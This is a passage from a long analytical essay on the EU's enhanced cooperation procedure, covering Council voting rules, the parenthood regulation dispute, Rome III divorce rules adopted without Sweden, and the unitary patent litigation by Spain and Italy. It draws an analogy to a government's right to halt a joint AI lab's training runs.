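# Enhanced cooperation in the European Union and the right to halt a joint AI lab

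## How some EU states can go ahead when others block

Enhanced cooperation is a procedure in the European Union (EU) treaties that lets nine or more of the 27 member states adopt common rules through the EU's institutions. The rules bind only the states that take part. The Council of the EU's explainer *Enhanced cooperation* (2026) describes the procedure as a way for a group to move forward when the full membership has failed to agree within a reasonable period. The states in the group are its participating states, and the rest are its non-participating states. The non-participating states usually include the blocking state, whose refusal prevented a decision by the whole EU.

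Three institutions make EU laws. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts proposals. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, debates and amends them. In the Council of the European Union, each member state is represented by the minister responsible for the subject, so justice ministers deal with family law and finance ministers with tax. On most subjects, Parliament and the Council must both agree to a law. On some sensitive ones, the Council decides alone after asking for Parliament's opinion, which the Council may ignore.

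### How the Council votes

Ministers use qualified majority voting for about 80% of the Council's legislative work, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*. A proposal needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Any 13 states can block a proposal, since only 14 then remain. A smaller group can also block it if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population. If only three states vote against a proposal, it passes even if the other 24 fall short of 65%, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), writing for the European Parliament's research service, explain that the minimum of four makes it harder for a few large states to block proposals together.

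Where unanimity is required, any state, however small, can defeat a proposal by voting against it, even if the other 26 support it. An abstention does not block the proposal, so a government that is unhappy with it can abstain and let the others decide. The rule covers a limited list of subjects that governments regard as sensitive, among them foreign policy, the admission of new members, the long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* also lists family law and the European prosecutor.

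### From a request to binding rules

Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) contains the principle of enhanced cooperation. Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), under the title *Enhanced Cooperation*, supply the detail. The Council first decides whether a group of states may start, a decision called the authorisation. The group adopts rules only after that.

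At least nine states must first ask the Commission to propose an enhanced cooperation, specifying its scope and objectives. The Commission may then submit a proposal for authorisation to the Council. If it declines, it must give the states its reasons. Parliament must also consent to the authorisation, which gives it more power at this stage than it has over some of the laws at stake. In family law, for example, the Council only has to consult Parliament before legislating, but states cannot start an enhanced cooperation without Parliament's consent.

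Once Parliament consents, the Council votes on the authorisation. All member states can vote, including those that do not want to take part. Article 329 sets no special majority, so the default of a qualified majority applies. The Council must also establish, as a condition of last resort, that the Union as a whole cannot reach the objectives within a reasonable period. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has largely left it to the Council to assess whether this condition is met.

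The Commission then proposes the rules themselves, and the group adopts them through the procedure the treaties set for that subject. Ministers from all member states may attend and speak, but only those from participating states vote. Under Article 330, unanimity requires the agreement of all participating states. A qualified majority is calculated from those states alone, as Poptcheva and Devaney note. In a group of nine, five states with 65% of the group's population could pass a proposal.

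A state that can veto a proposal cannot stop enhanced cooperation alone, because the Council then votes on whether the others may go ahead without it, and the objecting state has only one vote among many. To block the authorisation, it needs either twelve allies of any size or at least three allies who together with it hold more than 35% of the population. Enhanced cooperation therefore gets round one, two or three objectors, but a full blocking minority can still stop it at this stage. Since 15 states must vote in favour, a group of the minimum size, nine, also needs at least six other governments to support the authorisation. Those six need not join the group, and their vote commits them to nothing further.

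A state that stays out of enhanced cooperation cannot veto the group's rules, but where the subject requires unanimity, each participating state can still block them. The participants may unanimously agree to switch to qualified majority voting under Article 333, except for decisions with military or defence implications. Until they do, a government that joined to obstruct the group would have more power over the outcome than one that stayed out in protest.

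States cannot use enhanced cooperation where the Union has exclusive competence, meaning that only the Union may legislate, as in customs duties and trade policy. They can use it in foreign policy, but authorisation is much harder to get. The states send their request to the Council. The Commission and the Union's High Representative for foreign affairs give opinions, while Parliament is only informed. The Council must then authorise the group unanimously, so a single state can stop the cooperation before it starts. For a few matters of criminal justice and policing, authorisation is automatic and needs no Council vote.

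### What the states outside keep

The most valuable protection for a state that loses the vote on authorisation is that the group's acts do not bind it. Under Article 20, candidate countries also do not have to accept those acts when they join the Union.

Rules that bind nine states can still create burdens or risks for the other 18, and the treaties set several conditions to prevent this. Under Article 326 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), enhanced cooperation must not undermine the Union's economic, social and territorial cohesion or its internal market, where goods, services, capital and people move freely between member states. It also must not create barriers to trade or discrimination in trade between member states, or distort competition. Article 327 requires the group to respect the competences, rights and obligations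 of the states outside it.

These conditions are broad, and their effect depends on how judges interpret them. A non-participating state that believes the group has broken them can ask the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation or the rules. But it has to win a legal argument to stop a measure it could previously have blocked by voting no.

Under Article 332, the participating states pay for their cooperation unless all members of the Council, including those from non-participating states, agree otherwise. Any non-participating state can therefore veto a proposal to share this expenditure more widely. The exception is the institutions' administrative costs. All member states help to pay for these, including the officials and translators who work on the programme.

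Ministers from non-participating states can also follow the negotiations and speak in them, which gives them a chance to press for changes that would limit spill-over. The Commission must keep the Council and Parliament informed of how the cooperation develops. Non-participating states can also join later, because an enhanced cooperation stays open to every member state, and the Commission and the participating states must promote wide participation. Outside foreign policy, a state that wants to join notifies the Council and the Commission, and the Commission has four months to confirm the state's participation or set out what it must still do. If the Commission finds on a second examination that the state falls short, the state can take the matter to the Council, where only the participating states vote. A state that joins late must also comply with the acts the group has already adopted,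 even though it had no vote on them.

In return, Article 327 requires that states outside the group "shall not impede" the implementation of the cooperation by the participating states. The treaties do not define what counts as impeding. Read alongside the other articles, the duty allows an outside state to argue in the Council, refuse to contribute extra money and go to court, but not to obstruct the application of rules it was unable to prevent.

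### Origin and use

The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force since 1999, created the mechanism on terms so strict that no group used it. A majority of the member states had to take part, and any state could veto the creation of a group. According to EUR-Lex's *Enhanced cooperation*, a summary of the treaty changes, governments decided to relax these terms because they were preparing for a Union of 27 members. The Treaty of Nice, in force since 2003, removed the veto except in foreign policy and set the minimum at eight states. An objecting government could still refer the matter to the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, but this only led to a discussion and some delay. The ministers could then authorise the group by majority.

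The change at Nice mattered most to blocking states because, under the Amsterdam rules, a state that could veto a law could also veto other states' attempt to pass it among themselves.

The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009, raised the minimum number of participating states to nine and opened enhanced cooperation to defence. It also required Parliament's consent in every field outside foreign policy. In those fields, the Nice rules had often required the Council only to consult Parliament.

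The first authorisation followed in July 2010. By December 2026 five groups of states had adopted rules. These cover the law that applies to cross-border divorces, a unitary patent, the property of international couples, a European Public Prosecutor's Office that pursues fraud against the EU budget, and the 2026 loan to Ukraine. Eleven states obtained authorisation for a financial transaction tax in January 2013 but never adopted one. Five is a modest total for a mechanism that dates from 1999, but governments may add to it in family law.

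### The parenthood regulation

In December 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation that would require member states to recognise parenthood established in another member state. It would cover all children, however they were conceived or born and whatever their type of family, and it would create a European Certificate of Parenthood. EU law already requires this recognition for rights that derive from EU law, such as free movement, but not for other purposes. When a family moves, a parent may therefore lose the authority to decide on a child's schooling or medical treatment, and the child may lose inheritance rights. The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026) gives an estimate of around 2 million children in this position at the time of the proposal.

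Because the proposal concerns family law, its legal basis is Article 81(3) TFEU, which requires the Council to act unanimously after consulting Parliament. Agence Europe's *European Parliament supports recognition of parenthood throughout European Union* reports that Parliament backed the proposal in December 2023 by 366 votes to 145, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators in the Council soon had difficulty agreeing on surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child whom others will raise.

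The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on jurisdiction, applicable law, recognition of decisions* (2026), a note that the Cypriot presidency wrote for ministers in May 2026, describes what followed. In June 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency, offered the objecting states a combination of three safeguards. They could invoke a public policy exception, apply certain mandatory rules of their own, and use a separate national procedure to recognise parenthood after surrogacy. One delegation found this insufficient. Another said that its constitution prohibited recognition based on foreign surrogacy arrangements, and two more had objections that went beyond surrogacy. The remaining delegations hoped that the offer could become the basis of a compromise, but the proposal required unanimity, so any one of the four could block it. The Cypriot presidency concluded that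 the glass was "not even half full" after more than thirty working party meetings under seven presidencies.

Ministers discussed the subject again on 5 June 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Recognition of parenthood*, Finland, Austria, Spain, France, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia wanted safeguards for their national surrogacy bans, while the Belgian minister insisted that the regulation should cover children born through surrogacy. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, Portugal and Greece raised enhanced cooperation as an option if unanimity proved impossible.

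It is less clear which states were blocking by then. NewsIreland.EU's *Ireland leads majority on parenthood rights* (2026) names Hungary, Romania and Poland among the blocking states and attributes their refusal to the question of same-sex parents. But The Brussels Times' *EU continues to be divided on recognition of European parenthood*, on the June meeting, reported that Hungary and Poland now supported the proposal's purpose but had reservations about the application of national law. Agence Europe's *Recognition of parenthood throughout EU* lists different states, Italy, Estonia, Slovenia and Croatia, as refusing automatic recognition of surrogacy.

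On 4 December 2026 the justice ministers, chaired by Ireland, formally recorded that they were not unanimous on the recognition of parenthood. The Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026) describes this as a first step towards possible cooperation between interested states. A senior diplomat told NewsIreland.EU that significantly more than nine states supported going ahead. Luxembourg's justice minister hoped that as many states as possible would take part, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Supports Cross-Border Parenthood Recognition, Children's Rights at EU Justice Council* (2026). The ministers' formal record was still the latest development when Ziegler's *Surrogacy divides EU* (2026) discussed the dispute on 6 December.

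The registration helps to show that the condition of last resort has been met, but it authorises nothing by itself. The interested states must still send the Commission a request that sets out the scope and objectives of the cooperation. The Commission must then propose an authorisation, Parliament must consent, and the Council must approve it by qualified majority. After that, the Commission submits a new proposal for the rules themselves. The participating states must adopt it unanimously after consulting Parliament, because the voting rule of Article 81(3) still applies within the group.

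Hungary, Romania and Poland could not stop the authorisation on their own, since three states do not make a blocking minority. The vote on the rules may be harder to win. Austria, which raised the idea of enhanced cooperation but also wanted safeguards on surrogacy, would have a veto over the text as a participating state. Belgium would also have a veto if it joined. The dispute over surrogacy could therefore continue among the participating states, unless the compromise text that Ireland negotiated has settled it. Ireland's participation is also uncertain. It has an opt-out from EU justice measures, and in May 2026 it had not chosen to take part in the original proposal, although NewsIreland.EU counts it among the states that will go ahead. Denmark's opt-out keeps it out of the original proposal.

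If the group succeeds, a blocking state that stays outside will keep its own law on who counts as a parent, though it must still recognise parenthood where EU law already requires it. It will no longer be able to stop the other states from adopting common rules among themselves.

### The halt right

A joint AI lab is a proposed project in which several governments own and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A halt right is a member government's power to stop a deployment or a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The European cases help show how useful that right is if the other members can continue without the state that uses it.

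## Divorce law: going ahead without Sweden

Member states first used enhanced cooperation for divorce. When spouses have different nationalities or live in different countries, a court must decide whether it has the power to hear their divorce and which country's divorce law to apply. A French court, for example, may have to decide a divorce under Spanish law.

The EU already had common rules on which courts could hear a divorce case. A 2003 regulation known as Brussels II gives seven alternative grounds for a court to take a case, most of which depend on where the spouses live. The first court to receive an application keeps the case, and the other states bound by the regulation must recognise any divorce it grants. A later revision kept these rules.

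Member states had no common rule on which country's law a court should apply to an international divorce. *The Failure of the Establishment of a Common European Choice of Law* (Baarsma 2011) counts 18 member states whose courts looked for the law most closely connected to the couple, usually through residence or nationality. Another seven, including Sweden and Finland, applied their own law. The choice mattered because divorce laws differed widely. Sweden required no grounds, Cyprus could require five years of separation if the spouses did not agree, and Malta had no divorce. A spouse who filed first could therefore choose the court and, with it, the law. The Commission called this the "rush to court".

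In July 2006 the Commission proposed a regulation, soon nicknamed Rome III, to remove the incentive. Spouses could choose the governing law from a short list of countries they had close ties to. If they made no choice, the court would apply the law of the country where they both lived. If they lived in different countries, it would apply the law of the last country where they had both lived, then that of their common nationality, and only then its own. The proposal also changed some of the Brussels II rules on which courts could hear a case.

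The size of the problem was disputed from the start. The Commission estimated that 170,000 international couples divorced in the EU each year, about 19% of all divorces. A British House of Lords committee objected that only 13 member states had supplied data, and that Germany was the only large one. The Commission's figure for 2007, published three years later, was 140,000, or 13%.

### Sweden's refusal

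*Divorce, European Style* (Peers, 2010) explains that the Treaty of Nice had ended the unanimity requirement for most civil law cooperation but kept it for family law. Finland later described family law as "closely connected with fundamental values and traditions of member states", and governments were unwilling to be outvoted on it. The United Kingdom and Ireland used their right to stay out of the divorce proposal, and Denmark's opt-out excluded it, which left 24 states, each with a veto.

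Under Swedish law, a spouse has an unconditional right to divorce, subject only to a reflection period if the other spouse objects or if either of them lives with their own child under 16. The Swedish justice ministry's briefing *Rådets möte (rättsliga och inrikes frågor) 24-25 juli 2008* (2008) explains why the government objected to rules that could make Swedish courts apply foreign law. Some foreign laws require the applicant to prove a lasting breakdown of the marriage or misconduct by the other spouse, so applying them would make it harder for some people to get a divorce in Sweden. The government would accept common rules only if they let Swedish courts apply Swedish law.

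Beatrice Ask, Sweden's justice minister, argued at a meeting in January 2008 that the right to divorce was fundamental to gender equality. Dawn's *Sweden blocks EU move over divorce law* also reports that Franco Frattini, the EU's justice commissioner, replied that it was strange to suppose another democratic member state offered less protection. The Slovenian minister chairing the meeting raised a harder case, in which a German couple marry in Germany and the husband then moves to Sweden and files for divorce there. According to The Local, the minister thought it unfair to subject the wife to Swedish law when it had no connection with the marriage.

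Conflict of Laws' *Green Paper on applicable law in divorce matters unpopular in Brussels* recounts an example from the Swedish ministry. A Swedish woman marries an Iranian man in Sweden, moves with him to Iran and later comes home without him. Under the proposal, a Swedish court would have to apply Iranian divorce law.

Ask also told reporters that Sweden always applied Swedish law to divorce, which was not quite accurate. When both spouses are foreign citizens, a Swedish court can in some circumstances refuse a divorce because the law of their own country gives no ground for one. The ministry believed such refusals were extremely rare, and it expected the proposed regulation to require Swedish courts to apply foreign law in very few cases. The principle Sweden was defending would have affected few people, though the effect on some of them could have been serious.

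Other countries had different objections. Finland's justice minister, Tuija Brax, told Bruxelles2 that Finnish courts were unfamiliar with fault-based divorce (*The first enhanced cooperation… on divorce?*, 2008). The Dutch parliament questioned whether the EU had the power to act, because it calculated that international divorces affected only 0.074% of the population each year. Czech deputies preferred a worldwide convention. Malta feared that its courts would have to grant divorces, so the other states added a clause exempting courts from doing so if their national law did not provide for divorce. By the end of January 2008, Malta and the Netherlands had indicated that they would not oppose the text.

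Negotiators tried to satisfy Sweden too. Under one draft, courts would have had to use their own law if the applicable law did not allow divorce or gave the spouses unequal access to it because of their sex. This would have dealt with at least part of the Iranian problem. France suggested that a court should apply its own law whenever both spouses appeared before it and neither asked for another. Baarsma also describes an exception for a spouse with strong ties to the court's country, if the couple's last shared home elsewhere had lasted less than three years. None of this was enough for Sweden, because its courts would still have had to apply more restrictive foreign law in some cases.

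### From eight requests to seventeen participants

On 5 and 6 June 2008 the Council recorded that unanimity was impossible for the foreseeable future. Frattini had ruled out enhanced cooperation in January, but on 28 July eight states, then the minimum number, asked for it: Greece, Spain, Italy, Luxembourg, Hungary, Austria, Romania and Slovenia. Bulgaria followed in August and France in January 2009.

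The Commission gave no formal answer for nearly two years. Even some governments that liked the proposed rules doubted that a smaller group should adopt them. Regeringskansliet's *Fördjupat samarbete om val av lag för skilsmässa* (2010), a Swedish government memorandum, explains that some of them thought divorce too closely linked to other subjects, such as the couple's property. On 3 March 2010, Greece withdrew its request, which left nine states, the new minimum for enhanced cooperation under the Treaty of Lisbon.

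Viviane Reding became justice commissioner in February, and on 24 March the Commission proposed both the authorisation and the rules. Germany, Belgium, Latvia, Malta and Portugal then joined the group between 15 April and 4 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 12 July 2010 authorising enhanced cooperation* (2010), which authorised fourteen states to go ahead.

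Sweden might have found enough allies to block the authorisation. In late May, Justitiedepartementet's *Rådets möte (rättsliga och inrikes frågor) den 3-4 juni 2010* (2010) listed eleven other states that doubted whether enhanced cooperation was suitable, including the United Kingdom and Poland. Under the weighted voting then in force, those eleven and Sweden held 129 of the Council's 345 votes, and 91 were enough to block. But the same briefing stated that Sweden would not oppose the authorisation, and two of the eleven, Malta and Portugal, joined the participating states within days. No state voted against. Denmark, Poland and Sweden abstained, and ten states that did not intend to take part voted in favour. Finland regretted in a declaration that the negotiators had not been flexible enough to satisfy every state, though it preferred enhanced cooperation to an agreement outside the EU.

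The fourteen adopted the Rome III regulation (Regulation 1259/2010) on 20 December 2010. Its rules on the applicable law largely reproduced the draft that Sweden had rejected in 2008. Sweden had no vote on the text, but it criticised the clause for Malta as so broad that Maltese courts would almost never apply the regulation. The clause stayed in. Malta introduced divorce in 2011, before the regulation began to apply on 21 June 2012.

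Lithuania has applied the regulation since May 2014, Greece since July 2015 and Estonia since February 2018. They brought the number of participating states to 17, and no others have joined since. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands still do not take part.

### One marriage, two courts

Suppose Anna, who is Swedish, and Lukas, who is German, live in Berlin and have never agreed on which law should govern a divorce. They separate, and Anna moves to Stockholm while Lukas stays in Berlin.

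A German court can take the case at once, because the couple last lived together in Germany and Lukas still lives there. Germany participates in Rome III, so the court follows the order in Article 8 of *Council Regulation (EU) No 1259/2010* (2010). Because the spouses no longer live in the same country, the court applies the law of the country where they last lived together, in this case Germany, provided that they stopped living there together no more than a year before the application and that one of them still lives there. After a year that rule no longer applies, and Anna and Lukas have no common nationality, so the court applies its own law, which is also German. German law normally requires a year of separation before a divorce. If Lukas objects, Anna may also have to prove that the marriage has broken down, at least until they have been apart for three years.

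As a Swedish citizen, Anna can also file in Stockholm once she has lived in Sweden for six months. Sweden does not participate, so its court applies Swedish law. She does not need to prove anything about the marriage, and if Lukas objects, she only has to wait out a six-month reflection period. Germany must then recognise the divorce, even though a German court would have applied a different law.

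If Sweden had joined, the Stockholm court would also have had to follow Article 8. It would have applied German law if Anna filed within a year of leaving Berlin, and Swedish law if she filed later, because she and Lukas have no common nationality. For Anna, Sweden's refusal therefore matters only if she files between the sixth and the twelfth month. It would matter for longer if both spouses were German, as in the Slovenian minister's example, because under Article 8 their common nationality would make German law apply even after the first year.

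Lukas can still prevent Anna from using the Swedish court by filing first in Berlin. The German court would then keep the case and apply German law. The spouses could avoid this race to file by agreeing in writing on Swedish law. A German court would have to respect that agreement, because the regulation lets a couple choose the law of either spouse's nationality, even if that country does not participate. An agreement on German law would be less secure, since the Stockholm court is not bound by the regulation and would still apply Swedish law.

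### What staying out protected

Sweden wanted its courts to keep applying Swedish law, and they did. By staying out, it kept nearly everything its veto had protected. The participating states could adopt the rules they wanted because those rules applied only in their own courts.

The Commission had made this separation easier by dropping the changes to Brussels II from its 2010 proposal. Peers points out that the new regulation could not otherwise have left Brussels II untouched. The dropped changes would have affected the rules that decide which courts can act. Those rules bind Sweden, and it kept its vote on any future change to them.

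The arrangement still had some drawbacks. Swedes who live in a participating state may have to divorce under the group's rules, as the Swedish ministry acknowledged in 2010. Swedish courts must also recognise divorces that other courts grant under the new rules. The rush to court continues for couples like Anna and Lukas, who have links to both a participating and a non-participating state. Rome III removes the incentive to file first only when every court that could hear the case is in a participating state.

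But most of these disadvantages existed before 2010. A German court already decided for itself which law to apply to a Swede living in Germany, and Sweden already had to recognise the result. Anna and Lukas could also have raced each other to court. Sweden gave up the chance to make such cases more predictable, which it had never valued much. Baarsma reports that Sweden objected, among other things, that spouses rushed to court because of money and other claims linked to the divorce, which Rome III did not cover.

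Sweden did lose its influence over what the other states did. In November 2010 it formally regretted that the new regulation would restrict the right to divorce for certain groups, but explained that it had not wanted to block states that wished to cooperate, according to Justitiedepartementet's *Rådets möte (rättsliga och inrikes frågor) den 2-3 december 2010* (2010). Staying out would have been of little use if Sweden had wanted to secure an unconditional right to divorce throughout the EU. A veto would not have achieved that either, because it could only stop common rules, not change other countries' divorce laws.

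### The 2016 rules on couples' property

The next dispute over family law led a different group of states to go ahead. In 2011 the Commission proposed common rules for the property of international couples, with one regulation for married couples and another for registered partners. The rules covered which court decides, which law it applies and when other states must recognise the decision. Poland and Hungary blocked the proposals in December 2015, largely because they feared having to give effect to same-sex marriages and partnerships.

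In June 2016 the Council authorised 18 states to go ahead, and they adopted both regulations the same month. The rules have applied in full since 29 January 2019. Sweden and Finland joined this group, but Hungary, one of the eight states that had asked for enhanced cooperation on divorce, did not. Sweden thus accepted that its courts would sometimes apply foreign law to a couple's property, although it had refused this for divorce.

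Poland and Hungary gained even more from staying out than Sweden had. Swedish courts must recognise a divorce granted under Rome III because Brussels II binds Sweden separately. But the duty to recognise property decisions comes from the 2016 regulations, which bind only the participating states, so Polish and Hungarian courts can decide under their national law whether to recognise those decisions.

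## The unitary patent: going ahead without Spain and Italy

Sweden abstained when other states went ahead on divorce. Spain and Italy blocked a common EU patent later in 2010. When other states sought to go ahead without them, the two voted against it, were outvoted, and took the Council to court.

A patent gives its owner the right, for up to 20 years, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in a given territory. A unitary patent is a single patent that covers all the states in the scheme. The European Patent Office (EPO) in Munich grants it. The EPO belongs to an organisation of 39 states, including all 27 EU members and countries such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and is not an EU body.

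The EPO has examined applications centrally since the late 1970s, but the European patent it grants then becomes a bundle of national patents. As the EPO's *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025) explains, the owner has to pay renewal fees in each country and often file a translation there. If a competitor copies the invention, the owner may have to sue in several countries, whose courts can reach different results. An owner who requests unitary effect within a month of the grant gets one patent in place of the national ones in the participating states, pays one annual fee, and can enforce the patent, or lose it, in all those states at once. The EPO estimates that a unitary patent costs €7,388 over ten years, compared with €10,767 for a conventional European patent in four countries.

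### Why the patent needed a language rule

A patent's claims are the statements that define what its owner controls, and competitors have to understand them to know what they may not do. Unless the owner pays for translations, some competitors must read the claims in a foreign language. In 2011 the Commission estimated that a patent in all 27 member states cost more than €32,000, mostly because of translation, and that a unitary patent with separate Spanish and Italian patents would cost €6,500. Critics replied that only about 1% of owners sought protection in all 27 states.

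Under Article 118 TFEU, Parliament and the Council can create a European patent by the ordinary procedure, in which the Council votes by qualified majority. But the Council must decide the language arrangements unanimously. Since the patent could not work without them, any state that disliked the choice of languages could block the whole project.

The EPO works in English, French and German. On 30 June 2010 the Commission proposed that the EPO should grant unitary patents in one of these languages, with the claims translated into the other two. Applicants could still file in any EU language and would receive compensation for translation costs.

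Spain and Italy objected to this version of the unitary patent, though not to the idea of having one, arguing that it would favour companies that already worked in English, French or German. A firm in Munich could draft its own patents and read many of its competitors' in German, whereas a firm in Madrid or Milan would need a foreign language for both. They also argued that researchers from countries with other languages would find it harder to learn what existing patents covered.

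### The failed talks and the authorisation

Governments signed a convention in 1975 to create a common patent, but it never entered into force, and only seven of the twelve signatories ratified a 1989 revision. In July 2000 the Commission proposed an EU regulation instead. Ministers reached a political agreement in March 2003, but it collapsed a year later over the deadlines for translating claims and the legal status of the translations.

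Negotiations finally broke down in late 2010, according to the Council's authorising decision, which the Court of Justice of the EU reproduces in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013). That November, Belgium, which held the presidency, added compromises to the Commission's proposal on languages. The Council recorded on 10 November that it was not unanimous, and confirmed on 10 December that "insurmountable difficulties" made unanimity impossible for the foreseeable future.

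Twelve states, including Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Sweden, asked for enhanced cooperation in letters dated 7, 8 and 13 December. The Commission moved much faster than it had over divorce and proposed an authorisation on 14 December. Thirteen more states asked to join. Parliament consented in February 2011 by 471 votes to 160, and the Council authorised all 25 to go ahead on 10 March. Spain and Italy held only 56 of the 91 weighted votes needed to block the decision, and every other member state had already asked to take part.

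The 25 then disagreed over whether London, Munich or Paris should host the central division of a new patent court, and in June 2012 the leaders split it among the three cities. Parliament postponed its vote because the leaders also wanted to reduce the role of the Court of Justice in patent cases. Regulation 1257/2012, which created the patent, and Regulation 1260/2012, which set its language rules, followed on 17 December 2012.

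The language regulation kept the three languages but added some protection for people who use other languages. For a transitional period of up to twelve years, the owner must supply one further translation, into English if the patent is in French or German, and into any other official EU language if it is in English. This translation is for information only and has no legal force. If the owner accuses a firm of infringement, the firm can demand a full translation into an official language of its own member state.

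### The 2013 judgment

Spain and Italy brought their cases, C-274/11 and C-295/11, at the end of May 2011, and asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation. Ten governments defended the Council, including Sweden's, which had stayed out of the enhanced cooperation on divorce a year before. The Court dismissed both cases on 16 April 2013.

#### Misuse of powers

Spain and Italy argued that the real purpose of the authorisation was to shut them out of the negotiations on languages and deprive them of their veto under Article 118. They thought enhanced cooperation was meant for cases in which some states were not yet ready to join common action. They took the speed of the decision as confirmation that the Council was using the procedure to get round the unanimity rule.

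The Court of Justice of the EU replied that nothing in the treaties bars enhanced cooperation on subjects that require unanimity. Article 333 sets out how a unanimous vote works within a group, which would make no sense if groups could never act on such subjects. The condition of last resort also does not depend on why the Union as a whole cannot act. Some states may have no interest in acting, or all may want to act but be unable to agree on the content. The Court therefore found that the Council had not evaded the unanimity rule.

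Spain added that the group could have used the European Patent Convention, the treaty that set up the EPO, because it lets some of its members agree on a unitary patent among themselves. The judges agreed that this was possible but did not think it made enhanced cooperation improper.

The judges examined the legal question fully, because it concerned the meaning of the treaties, but they hardly examined the Council's motives. To prove misuse of powers, an applicant needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that an institution acted solely or mainly for an improper purpose, or to evade a procedure that the treaty prescribes. Once the judges had decided that a group of states may lawfully go ahead after a veto, evidence that the Council wanted to overcome a veto could do little to help Spain and Italy.

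#### Exclusive competence

The Union has exclusive competence over the competition rules needed for the internal market, so member states cannot use enhanced cooperation in that field. Spain and Italy argued that patent law belongs in this field because a patent is a monopoly and the rules on its scope determine how firms may compete.

The judges disagreed. Article 118 gives the Union its power over intellectual property "in the context of the establishment and functioning of the internal market", and the Union shares responsibility for the internal market with its members. Patent rules affect competition, but in the treaty "competition rules" refers specifically to Articles 101 to 109, which cover matters such as cartels and state aid. The same reasoning applied to the language rules because they were closely tied to the patent. Here too the Court interpreted the treaty for itself and gave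 the Council's opinion no special weight.

#### Last resort

This argument depended most on what had happened in the negotiations. Spain pointed out that less than six months had passed between the Commission's language proposal and its proposal for enhanced cooperation. It did not think the years since 2000 should count, because the Council had not discussed languages in substance after 2003. Italy accepted that the Court could carry out only a limited review, but argued that the talks had been too brief even by that standard and that the Council had given too little explanation.

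The Court of Justice of the EU called the condition "particularly important". If any failed negotiation were enough, governments would have less reason to look for a compromise among all members. The Council may therefore authorise a group of members to go ahead only when legislation for the whole Union is impossible in the foreseeable future.

But the judges left the Council to decide whether that was so, because it was "best placed" to know whether governments were willing to compromise. They checked only whether the Council had examined the relevant facts carefully and impartially and given adequate reasons, and found that it had. The legislative process had begun in 2000, and ministers had discussed many language arrangements without finding one that enough states supported. Spain and Italy had produced no specific evidence to the contrary. A short explanation was enough because both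 had taken part in the talks and knew why they had failed.

Under this test, the more firmly a blocking state refuses every offer, the easier it becomes for the Council to show that agreement is impossible. To prove that the Council acted too soon, the state needs evidence that a compromise was within reach, which probably means evidence of concessions it was prepared to make. In the patent case, the applicants asserted that a real chance of agreement remained but could not identify a proposal that would have won enough support.

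#### Harm to the internal market

Finally, Spain and Italy argued that uniform protection in part of the Union would draw innovative businesses away from the states outside it. They said it would also distort competition in favour of firms that worked in the three languages, make researchers less mobile and widen the technological gap between member states. They doubted that the patent would bring any more uniformity, since national patent laws already complied with the European Patent Convention.

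On uniformity, the judges answered that national law still defined the protection a European patent gave in each country, while the new patent would give the same protection in all 25 participating countries. They also rejected the idea that limiting it to those 25 was harmful in itself, because any enhanced cooperation binds only the states that take part. They refused to consider the effects of the language rules in a challenge to the authorisation, because the rules were still only a proposal when the Council authorised the group.

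The judges did not weigh economic evidence about where firms would invest or what translation would cost them. Their review on this point was even narrower than on the last-resort requirement, where they had looked at the history of the negotiations.

The Court of Justice of the EU also had to interpret Article 327, which requires a group to respect the rights of the states outside it. Spain complained that it could never join if the others adopted language rules it rejected. The Court held that the group may adopt rules to which an outsider would not have agreed, as long as they do not prevent the outsider from exercising its own powers and rights. A state that joins later must accept the existing rules anyway. The rights that the group had to respect did not include the veto that Spain and Italy had lost.

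### Spain's second defeat

Spain had already brought two more cases in March 2013, against the regulations themselves. It challenged the patent in C-146/13 and the language rules in C-147/13. The Court dismissed both on 5 May 2015.

In the first case, Spain objected that the regulation relied on patents granted by the EPO, an organisation outside the EU whose decisions the EU courts cannot review. The Court replied that the regulation only determined what effect those patents would have in the participating states, and did not incorporate the EPO's procedure for granting them. The Court also allowed those states to give the EPO administrative tasks and to set renewal fees jointly through a body called the Select Committee.

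The judges considered the language rules only in the second case, four years after the 25 states had been authorised to go ahead. They agreed that the regulation treated the EU's official languages differently, but found that this served a legitimate aim, which was to make patents cheaper and easier to obtain. Unlike the 2013 judgment, this one compared the burden on people who worked in other languages with the benefit of lower costs. The judges found the different treatment proportionate because of the safeguards, which included compensation for applicants who filed in other languages, translations during a transitional period and the right of an accused firm to a translation. A court awarding damages must also consider whether a small business acted in good faith before it received that translation.

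### Whether to act, or how

Some legal scholars shared the two governments' view that enhanced cooperation is for disputes over whether to act, not over how. If some states do not want a common patent, the others can create one without taking anything from them. But Spain and Italy wanted a patent too, and disagreed only about its languages. The treaty requires unanimity on languages so that the larger language groups cannot impose their choice on the rest. On this view, a state's veto loses much of its value before anyone uses it, because every government knows that the majority can go ahead with its own version if the talks fail. The majority therefore has less reason to offer the minority anything.

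A good reply is that a court would find it hard to apply the distinction between "whether" and "how", since governments rarely oppose a goal in every possible form. Sweden would have accepted common rules on divorce if they had let its courts apply Swedish law, so that dispute was also partly about how to act. If the distinction decided cases, a government that claimed to support the goal but rejected every text would have more power than one that opposed the goal openly. The veto also keeps some of its effect, because Spain does not have to accept a system it voted against.

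I find the reply convincing as a reading of the treaties, but it does not remove the loss of bargaining power.

 That loss matters more for patents than it did for divorce, because Spanish firms do business throughout the participating states.

The second complaint was that judicial control had become illusory. The Council decides whether its own negotiations have failed, and the judges check only that the Council examined the question and gave reasons. They will not consider the effects of rules that do not yet exist, and by the time the rules exist, the participating states are already cooperating. In 2014, the Court also found the United Kingdom's objections to the authorisation for a financial transaction tax premature.

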